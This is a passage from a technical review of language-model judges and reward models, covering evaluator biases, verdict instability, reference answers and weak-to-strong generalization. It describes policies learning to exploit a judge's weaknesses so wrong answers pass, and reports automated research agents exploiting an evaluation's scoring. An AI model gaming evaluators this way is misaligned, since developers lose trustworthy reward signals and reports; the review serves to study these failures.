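The rates probably overstate the bias of the better judges. After the changes, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by more than 21 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo was clearly swayed by the attractive features added to the answers, while many of Claude's reversals look more like close calls.

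**Order.** Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions twice and had judges compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that order bias is now negligible in five more recent models, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But it tested them with pairs of identical answers, which the judges of 2023 already called a tie. The table's 25.4% for Kimi K2 is better evidence because it comes from answers that differ, and it suggests that order bias still needs checking.

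**Length.** Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. More recent judges vary in whether they favor longer or shorter answers, and in how strongly. On Soumik's scale, where positive values mean a preference for the longer of two equally good answers, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Apparent substance seems to matter more than length itself. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that GPT-4o-mini always preferred an answer with elaborate but empty clauses to a plain one with the same content, but marked down obvious filler.

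**Tone and formatting.** Confident answers swayed Hosking's crowd workers, and they also sway older and specialised judge models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, changed only 5.9% of its correct verdicts in response to a confident tone. Formatting has a stronger effect. In Soumik's test, four of the five judge models strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two people.

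### Verdicts that change on a rerun

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same judge can return different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models each judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the judge's most common verdict. About half the pairs were nearly stable, but one reached 56%, which was possible because judges could also declare a tie. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and varied their order, so the average is higher than it would be in ordinary use and may include some order bias.

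Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model always pick the most likely token. That lowered the rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. In larger tests at temperature zero, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still changed 4.9% of its verdicts on the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.13%. A likely cause is that servers process requests in varying batches, which changes the order of additions and so the rounding, although Ayyagari did not test this.

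Such noise mostly averages out when ranking models, and all ten of Gemini's runs put the same models at the top. Training also averages over many verdicts. If 13.6% of verdicts are wrong at random, about 73% of the signal remains (1 − 2 × 0.136), by the formula of Cai and colleagues. More of the signal is lost on closely matched answers, because verdict changes are concentrated there, and GRPO mostly compares such answers.

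### Favor for similar models

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a judge, gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they had too little data to conclude that the models preferred their own answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) shows why using a different model as judge may not be enough to guard against self-preference.

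One measure of how similar two models are is how often they choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, corrected for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and make the same mistake about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 86%, their similarity is (0.86 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.6. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

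Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the 39 models' accuracy (the correlations between similarity and marks were then 0.35 to 0.65). For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

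Goel and colleagues call a judge's preference for models similar to itself an affinity bias, like that of interviewers who favor candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that the judge doesn't recognize mistakes it would have made itself. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way, training rewards the policy for errors it shares with the judge. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so as models improve, it may become harder to find a judge whose errors differ from the policy's.

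### What each remedy fixes

Showing the judge each pair in both orders, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times, removes the advantage of position. This requires twice as many judgments and turns many close comparisons into ties. It does not correct for length, formatting or shared mistakes. Soumik combined swapping with criteria and step-by-step reasoning, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but made no clear difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

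Taking the majority verdict of several runs reduces random variation. In Yagubyan's data, one run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90% and eleven runs 95%. For the less stable half of the pairs, reaching 90% took fifteen runs. But voting makes a consistent bias worse. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time, the majority of eleven votes will pick it 99% of the time.

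A panel of different judges can cancel out the quirks of any one of them, provided they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If half of each judge's errors fall on pairs that all three get wrong, the figure is 13%, and if they share all their errors, it stays at 20%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as part of their reliability. Goel's results suggest choosing judges that make different mistakes, which using models from different companies doesn't guarantee.

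**Length correction.** Some benchmarks estimate how much a judge rewards length and subtract it. One way is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + c(x_A − x_B))

Here q is the quality of an answer, x is its length, and c is the judge's bias toward length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't separate q from c. Suppose a long answer has x = 1, a short one has x = 0, and the judge prefers the long one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. The two answers may be equally good with c = 1, or the long one may be better by 1 with c = 0. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, no matter how many other answers the judge compares.

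Length correction usually assumes that quality is unrelated to length. It helped on LLMBar, a benchmark that suits this assumption because it pairs each good answer with a worse one that has superficial appeal. It hurt on SummEval and Nectar, where longer answers tended to be better. If a longer medical answer scores 1 point more because it states the maximum dose and when to seek emergency care, subtracting 1 point for length removes the credit for including that information. In simulations, correction began to do harm once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup.

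Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose two solutions. A developer can test the correction on ten or more items with trusted labels and keep it only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to those labels. Alternatively, the judge can see the same content in a short and a long version, so that any difference in its verdicts must come from presentation. Correction isn't always worthwhile, however. Among 15 judges, five cheap models found more of the truly best answers after correction, with gains of 20 to 32 percentage points, but frontier models did not improve.

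**Training against bias.** Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning on pairs of answers with distracting features added, which cut the bias rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 26.9% to 10.8%. Similar training on ordinary pairs cut it only to 20.7%. They trained and tested on the same kinds of bias, so a policy trained against the judge might still exploit a bias that the training left out. The judge's accuracy on unmodified pairs rose only from 71.8% to 72.1%, so it still chose the worse answer more than a quarter of the time.

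## Can a judge grade an answer it could not have produced?

Zhou and colleagues trained their judge against bias. Many of its remaining mistakes may have occurred simply because it couldn't identify the right answer.

One intuition is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. If this held generally, a judge could supervise a policy that solves harder problems than the judge can. The conflicting intuition is that a judge who doesn't know the answer can only grade how plausible it sounds. If a model states that a small town received its charter in 1387, nothing in the answer helps the judge decide whether the year is right.

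Whether a judge can grade an answer it could not have produced depends on the task. Checking an answer is easier than producing one when the answer itself contains the evidence, as with a factorisation, a completed sudoku or a proof short enough to follow, but not when the evidence is elsewhere, as with a recalled fact. Professional work often requires both kinds of checking. Anyone can recompute the sums in a tax return, but only someone who knows the tax rules can tell whether it applies the right ones.

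### How much a model gains by checking itself

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the advantage of checking over solving. A model answered each question 128 times, scored all its own answers, and kept those with high scores. The generation–verification gap is the resulting gain in accuracy:

gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all answers

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and the model keeps 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the largest possible gain, here 60 points, which gives a relative gap of one third.

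On two sets of mathematics problems, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap whenever they wrote out their reasoning before scoring, meaning they could recognise right answers more reliably than they produced them. The smallest models gained nothing from nearly every scoring method, even though they solved some of the problems. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the answering model's ability.

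Most models gained nothing on factual recall, or on reasoning tasks beyond their ability. This fits the division between the two intuitions, since a mathematical solution includes steps that a judge can check, unlike a recalled fact. Filtering also can't raise accuracy if all 128 answers are wrong, even with a perfect judge, so the positive results concern questions that the answering model can solve at least occasionally.

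### Questions a model answers inconsistently

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built a test from such questions. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style gives few clues to which is right. The 350 pairs cover general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42).

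When answers are scored right or wrong, GRPO also learns only from questions that the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so JudgeBench resembles the comparisons a judge faces in training. Many strong models of 2024, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that reward models scored between 59% and 64%. A reward model that guessed would score 50%, because it rates each answer separately and so can't contradict itself when the order of the answers changes.

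GPT-5 scored 84.9% in the comparison with FARE, which is a large improvement, but this doesn't show that it can judge answers to questions it can't solve. The questions come from 2024 test sets, and GPT-5 can probably answer most of them. A fairer test would use questions that GPT-5 sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and pair its right answers with its wrong ones. Tan and colleagues designed their procedure so that others can repeat it with new questions, and they acknowledge that the existing pairs may be especially hard for GPT-4o.

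### Financial questions with and without an expert's answer

JudgeBench assumes a link between answering and judging. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this link directly, and also tested whether an expert's answer can make up for gaps in the judge's knowledge. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions, each with a full reference answer. Writing and verifying each question and answer took about an hour. Six language models answered these questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, giving 1,200 responses in total. Three people marked each response as correct, incorrect or not sure, and a single wrong step made the whole response incorrect. The researchers left out the 14% of responses without a clear verdict.

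One conversation concerns IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on March 31, 2024 and $9,000 on March 31, 2025. The question asks how the lease affects her financial statements for 2023. Telephones count as low-value items, so the standard lets her spread the cost evenly:

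1. The payments total $21,000 over two years, or $10,500 a year.
2. The lease covers nine months of 2023, so the expense for that year is $7,875.
3. She has paid only $3,000 by then, so she records the other $4,875 as an accrued expense.

A wrong answer can look equally competent. It might be right that a two-year lease is too long for the short-lease exemption, but wrongly enter the telephones on the balance sheet as an asset with a matching debt. A judge that has forgotten the separate exemption for low-value items could recompute every line and find nothing wrong. If the judge has the expert's answer, it only has to look for $7,875 and $4,875.

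Five of the six models also served as judges. They saw no reference, a reference they had written themselves, or the expert's reference. The table shows their agreement (kappa) with the human graders when the judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly itself and questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Expert reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Expert reference |
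|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it could not. If we ignore ties, this means it chose the correct response about 93% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Writing an answer first helped every judge, but only on questions it could answer. The remedy that Zheng and colleagues tried in mathematics, having the judge solve the problem first, therefore depends on the judge's solution being right.

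When GPT-4o had the expert's answer, it reached 0.83 on the questions it couldn't answer itself, so a judge that knew the solution could tell the responses apart fairly easily. This is evidence against the explanation that these questions are harder and so produce responses that are harder to tell apart.

An expert reference can matter more than the size of the judge. When the judges graded one response at a time, the small Qwen model with expert references had a kappa of 0.63 over all questions, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without them. Five reward models that ranked at the top of a popular benchmark also did poorly, scoring between 0.24 and 0.44 on the paired responses. METEOR, a formula that mostly counts words shared with the expert's answer, scored 0.28 on the same task.

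All these judges date from 2024 or earlier. A current model would presumably answer more of the questions and judge them better, but it would have the same difficulty with harder questions. If a developer trains a model on questions at the limit of its ability and uses a judge of similar ability, those are the questions on which the judge is least reliable.

### When the reference is wrong

The judges' instructions stated that the reference was always correct, so an error in it can lead to wrong grades. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of them. One faulty reference gives the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero. The correct area is 3, but GPT-4 dropped a minus sign and concluded that the three points lie on a line. A judge that follows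 this reference will reject every correct answer.

Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o references that people had confirmed were correct, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with expert references deliberately altered to be wrong. So a reference's correctness matters much more than whether a person wrote it, and judges do worse with a subtly wrong reference than with none.

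A judge with enough knowledge can sometimes recognize that a reference answer is wrong and overrule it. In one case, the altered reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o detected the swap and accepted the correct response. No other judge overruled a reference, and a judge without knowledge of the subject has no grounds for doing so.

Even the experts' references contain small errors. One published example uses an appraised value of $550,744,249 instead of the $550,750,000 given in the question, and gives a ratio as 33.24% when it should be 33.26%. Neither error changes the answer when rounded to the nearest percent. However, the human graders also saw the references and had to treat them as correct, even if they spotted a mistake. A larger error would therefore have skewed the graders' and the judge's grades in the same way, and their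 agreement would have hidden it. This probably makes the expert references look slightly better than they are, although the good result with GPT-4o's verified references suggests that most of the benefit is real.

### Errors a model cannot fix by itself

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found a weaker form of the same link in newer models. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of errors in answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, including programming, mathematics and logic puzzles. For example, one error removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with feedback that explained how to fix the error and once without. If only the revision with feedback fixed the error, a judge comparing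 the two should prefer that revision.

Gemini 3 Flash judged such pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. It chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it could fix the error only with feedback. It failed more than twice as often in the second case but still did far better than guessing, so a model can often recognise a correction that it would not have made unaided.

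A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the corrected revision in about 81% of the pairs from Qwen3-8B but only 54.6% of those from Gemini 3 Flash. The Gemini 3 Flash pairs involve errors that a fairly strong model had failed to fix by itself, and these were evidently hard for the stronger judge too.

But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the original answers with the faulty versions, which were almost identical apart from the planted error. It preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error. Even if all its mistakes in that comparison had fallen on the 205 errors in the second group, it would have been right about more than three quarters of them. It did worse with the revisions, which changed many other things. Revisions without feedback made relatively more changes of style, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that these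 attracted the judge. A judge that can detect an error may therefore still overlook it when the answers differ in many other ways.

These results depend on labels from another model, which decided whether each revision had fixed the error. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on complaints taken from real conversations (0.24). On the real conversations, the judge chose the revision labelled better in only 34% to 54% of cases, but this is weak evidence that it judged badly, because the labels are so unreliable.

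### Missing knowledge or missing documents?

A judge may also fail because it was not given the information it needs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who all work at the company Hosho, argue that what a judge is shown matters more than how good the judge is. In one example, a user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

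Kumar and colleagues then had three judges decide whether a source document supported each of 1,100 claims. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest judge, but its greater ability gave it almost no advantage.

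If the problem is a missing document, a stronger judge should do little better, because it can't guess the contents of a document it hasn't seen. If the problem is that the judge lacks knowledge or skill, a stronger one should do better with the same material. The results on the 1,100 claims match the first prediction, and the earlier experiments match the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged about 81% of the pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B correctly, while Qwen3-8B judged about 68% of the same pairs correctly. In the finance study, GPT-4o saw the same kind of material for every question but judged well only on the questions it could answer.

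Some of Kumar and colleagues' own results also show that the judge's ability matters. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B revised its solutions to arithmetic problems after a judge criticised them. The judge saw the full problem, so it had all the information it needed. The share of correct solutions fell from 88% to 86% when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, but rose by about 6 percentage points when Claude Haiku 4.5 was.

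Each explanation therefore accounts for different failures. In training, a developer can usually fix the first kind easily by showing the judge everything the policy saw, including instructions and retrieved documents. Feedback from a judge that lacks this material can be worse than no feedback. When a judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format and length, models that acted on its criticism lowered the share of requirements their answers met by 8 percentage points. The same models improved their answers when simply told to revise them.

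Kumar and colleagues recorded 81 predictions before the experiments that tested them, and only 32 met the thresholds they had set. They kept these records in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm the dates. The result for the 1,100 claims doesn't depend on these records, because it uses labels that others had already published.

### Where a reference answer misleads

Kumar and colleagues also found that a correct reference answer makes the judge less accurate on some tasks. The table gives the balanced accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on short factual questions and on news summaries.

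| What the judge sees besides the output | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| The source text | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| A correct reference answer | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.618 |

A factual question has one right answer, so the judge can compare a response with the reference. But a news article has many good summaries, and the judge may treat an accurate detail as invented if the reference summary omits it. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the article and 70% when it also had the reference, although the article still contained the evidence for those sentences.

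A judge's own belief about the answer may act like a bad reference. On the factual questions, a judge given no source flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and use it as the standard. The two prompts were also worded differently, so this is only a guess, but it fits the poor results of judges that wrote their own references in the finance study.

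The finance questions suited reference answers because the analysts had written each question to have one clear solution. A treatment plan or a legal memo can be good in many ways, so a judge with a single reference answer might penalise sound alternatives. For such work, developers often use a list of criteria instead.

When a question has a single correct answer, writing a reference answer is a good use of an expert's time, because the reference can be used to grade every response to that question. If an expert spends an hour on a question and its answer, and the policy gives 64 responses, as in DeepSeek's experiments, that is less than a minute of expert time per response. Confirming a model's answer may take even less time than writing one, and judges did nearly as well when given confirmed model answers as references. But a model can supply a correct reference only for a question it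 can answer. For other questions, the developer needs an expert who can solve the problem, and these are also the questions on which a similar model is least reliable as a judge.

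## Is the evaluator's accuracy a ceiling on the trained model?

If a judge picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, a policy trained on its verdicts can end up right more often than the judge, or much less often. This depends largely on whether the judge's mistakes are random or follow a pattern in the answers that the policy can learn.

### Random errors

Suppose an evaluator sometimes records the opposite of the preference it meant to record, with probability ε, whatever the answers contain. Without these slips it would prefer answer A with probability p. The chance that the recorded label favors A is then

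p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

An error rate of ε multiplies the better answer's lead over an even split by (1 − 2ε), so that answer stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. If 60% of careful raters would choose A and ε is 0.25, A's share of the labels falls to 55%. This is the same formula Cai and colleagues use, with both error rates equal to ε.

A lead half as large takes four times as many labels to detect, because the random variation in an average of n labels falls with the square root of n. If a fraction ε of the labels flip, the number needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². This factor is about 1.6 at ε = 0.1, 4 at ε = 0.25, 25 at ε = 0.4 and 100 at ε = 0.45. In the example, it takes about 65 labels to be 95% sure that the majority favors A if no labels flip, and about 270 if a quarter of them do. The formula is most accurate for close comparisons, which also matter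 most late in training.

In practice nobody labels one pair 270 times, because a reward model pools the evidence from many similar pairs. With enough labels, it can rank answers correctly even if a quarter of them are wrong. But the wrong labels narrow the gaps between its scores. No answer can win more than 75% of the recorded comparisons, so the gap between two scores can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.1.

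### Errors that follow the content

Two hypothetical evaluators are each right on 75% of single verdicts. The first has a 75% chance of being right on each pair. The second has a 90% chance on 70% of pairs but only a 40% chance on the other 30%, where the worse answer sounds more confident. The table shows how often the better answer gets the majority of several labels from each evaluator.

| Labels per pair | Random errors | Errors that follow confidence |
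|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 11 | 97% | 77% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 71% |

For the second evaluator, extra labels help a little at first because they average out random errors on ordinary pairs. After that, accuracy falls towards 70%, the share of ordinary pairs, because voting makes a consistent bias worse. A reward model follows the same pattern. With few labels, it may miss the connection between confidence and winning, but with many it learns that connection well, because it converges on the evaluator's preferences rather than the truth.

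As with InstructGPT's contractors, new labels from the same source can't expose the problem, so someone who doesn't share that source's errors, such as a domain expert, has to label at least some of the pairs.

Real evaluators make both kinds of mistake, but the mistakes that worry people mostly depend on the content being evaluated, as with Hosking's crowd workers and the judges in the finance study.

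### When training changes the error rate

The evaluator's accuracy, treated as fixed so far, changes during reinforcement learning because the policy keeps changing the answers that the evaluator sees. Suppose a policy gives 100 answers, of which 30 are right, and the evaluator accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Suppose training then leaves the policy's accuracy unchanged but alters the style of its wrong answers until the evaluator accepts 80% of those too.

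| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| Acceptance rate | 38% | 80% |
| Judge's verdicts that are correct | 80% | 38% |
| Policy's accuracy | 30% | 30% |

The judge's accuracy has fallen by more than half, even though its model and prompt haven't changed. Its verdicts no longer indicate whether an answer is right, since it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. The developer can't see this from the reward, because the judge would also have accepted 80% of the answers if training had taught the policy to answer every question correctly.

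A judge's accuracy therefore depends on which answers it is judging. Its accuracy on the starting policy's answers sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well the trained policy will perform. Experiments on reward hacking can show how often policies actually drift this way.

### Students that outperform their supervisor

The main evidence against a strict ceiling comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what will happen when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They couldn't test that directly, so they put a small model in the place of the human. Each experiment had three steps:

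1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. These are the weak labels, and some are wrong.
2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (upper reference − supervisor)

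In one of the smaller experiments, on image recognition, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old network with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. With AlexNet's labels, the model recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 42%. A model that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

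The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pre-training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR with simple fine-tuning | With the best method tried |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | nearly 80%, up from about 25%, for the widest gap between models |
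| Chess puzzles | near 0 for the weakest supervisors, above 40% for narrow gaps | higher, especially for large students, when models of intermediate size passed the labels along |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | about 10%, almost never above 20% | about 10 to 20 points higher, after extra training on the text of the answers |

The last row is closest to RLHF, because it concerns training a reward model, but it is also the weakest. Burns and colleagues conclude that, without improvements, RLHF will probably scale poorly to models far beyond human ability.

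### Why the student can do better

Burns and colleagues explain that a student can outperform the small model that labeled its data because it already learned a good deal about the task in pre-training, and it mostly uses the weak labels to identify which task to do. For example, a large model that can already tell whether a sentence follows from a paragraph only needs to learn that the labels are about this. Random noise in the labels can't be the main reason because, as Burns and colleagues point out, a small model's errors depend on the example, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

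The pattern of imitation supports this. Larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although training pushed all of them to copy the labels. The method behind the 80% figure takes the idea further by mixing the student's own opinion into its training target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own prediction, rose to 0.75. If the supervisor gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student's confident prediction that it is true is rounded to 1, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student learns to disagree with the supervisor. The rounding threshold relied on knowing that about half the examples were positive, which suits yes-or-no questions with balanced classes but not open-ended writing. The method also helps only when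 the student's confidence is usually justified, because it would make a confidently wrong student more confident.

The students also learned some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell, well before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on that task and about 15 on the language questions, but finding the peak requires correct labels. With unlimited weak labels, simple fine-tuning should lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Early experiments also suggested that students generalize better when the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate, as one would expect from the distinction between random and systematic errors.

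Even correct labels can limit a model if they cover only easy problems. In a related test on chess, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on easy puzzles with correct solutions, then tested them on hard ones. The models did no better on the hard puzzles than before the fine-tuning, and sometimes did slightly worse. Large models often did better than this when the same kind of test used language questions. But an expert who can label only the easy problems in a field can't assume that a model trained on those labels will solve the hard ones.

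### How far the result carries over to people

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, future models will be very good at predicting what people say, so they may easily reproduce human errors, whereas the GPT-4 models had no particular practice at imitating smaller models. Second, much of the relevant knowledge was probably in the human-written text the students were trained on. A model that exceeds all human experts would have to draw on knowledge that nobody had written down, which may be harder to bring out with weak labels. The image experiment partly addresses the second concern, since the stronger model there was pretrained without classification labels.

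A third gap, which matters more for RLHF, is that the study measured how well a reward model predicts preferences but left out the reinforcement stage that follows. A student that copies only a few of its supervisor's errors may do well on a fixed test, but a policy can still find and exploit those errors. Burns and colleagues call this an open question.

Later theory mostly agrees with the experiments. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error. The bounds imply that the supervisor must generalize well and have confidence that matches its accuracy, and that the student shouldn't train on the weak labels for too long. Under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Without those assumptions, disagreement doesn't guarantee improvement, because the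 student can also disagree by making new mistakes.

The highest PGR so far comes from a 2026 project in which language models did the research. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on a chat dataset. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Copies of Claude then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

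This doesn't mean that the problem is nearly solved, because the agents searched for methods with access to an evaluation server, and computing a PGR requires correct labels. People supervising a more capable model would not have those labels. Anthropic writes in its technical account that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated, and it names overfitting to the metric as a danger. The gains then vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The lower figure of 0.23 is probably a fairer guide to what known methods achieve on such a task.

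### Does a better test score mean a better teacher?

Most developers can't run a full training experiment for every candidate judge, so they choose one by its benchmark score. An early study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard test, correlated with worse results from the models trained with them.

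*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder replacement for RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, and about 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

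Malik and colleagues then compared the benchmark scores with how well reward models performed in two uses. One is best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions in areas including mathematics, coding and factual recall. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. This is high, but a high correlation is easier to get with such a wide range of reward models.

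In the second use, they trained a policy with PPO, once with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Very poor reward models gave poor results. But every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark brought the policy to about the same level, roughly the 60.3 of a model trained directly on the same preference data. Within that range, an evaluator almost 19 points better hardly improved the policy. One possible reason is that many of the weaker reward models' extra errors were more or less random and averaged out over training.

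Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the worst policies. This happened when the reward model and the policy started from different models, for instance when Malik and colleagues built the reward model on Meta's Llama Instruct and the policy on a Tulu model. Policies also did worse when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues call benchmark accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training, and they advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

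This seems to conflict with Goel's results, which suggest choosing a judge whose mistakes differ from the policy's. Both could be right, because a reward model related to the policy may be better at telling the policy's typical answers apart but worse at noticing errors the two models share. The benchmarks that Malik and colleagues used provide little evidence about the second effect in open-ended professional work.

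### Scores that are too close together

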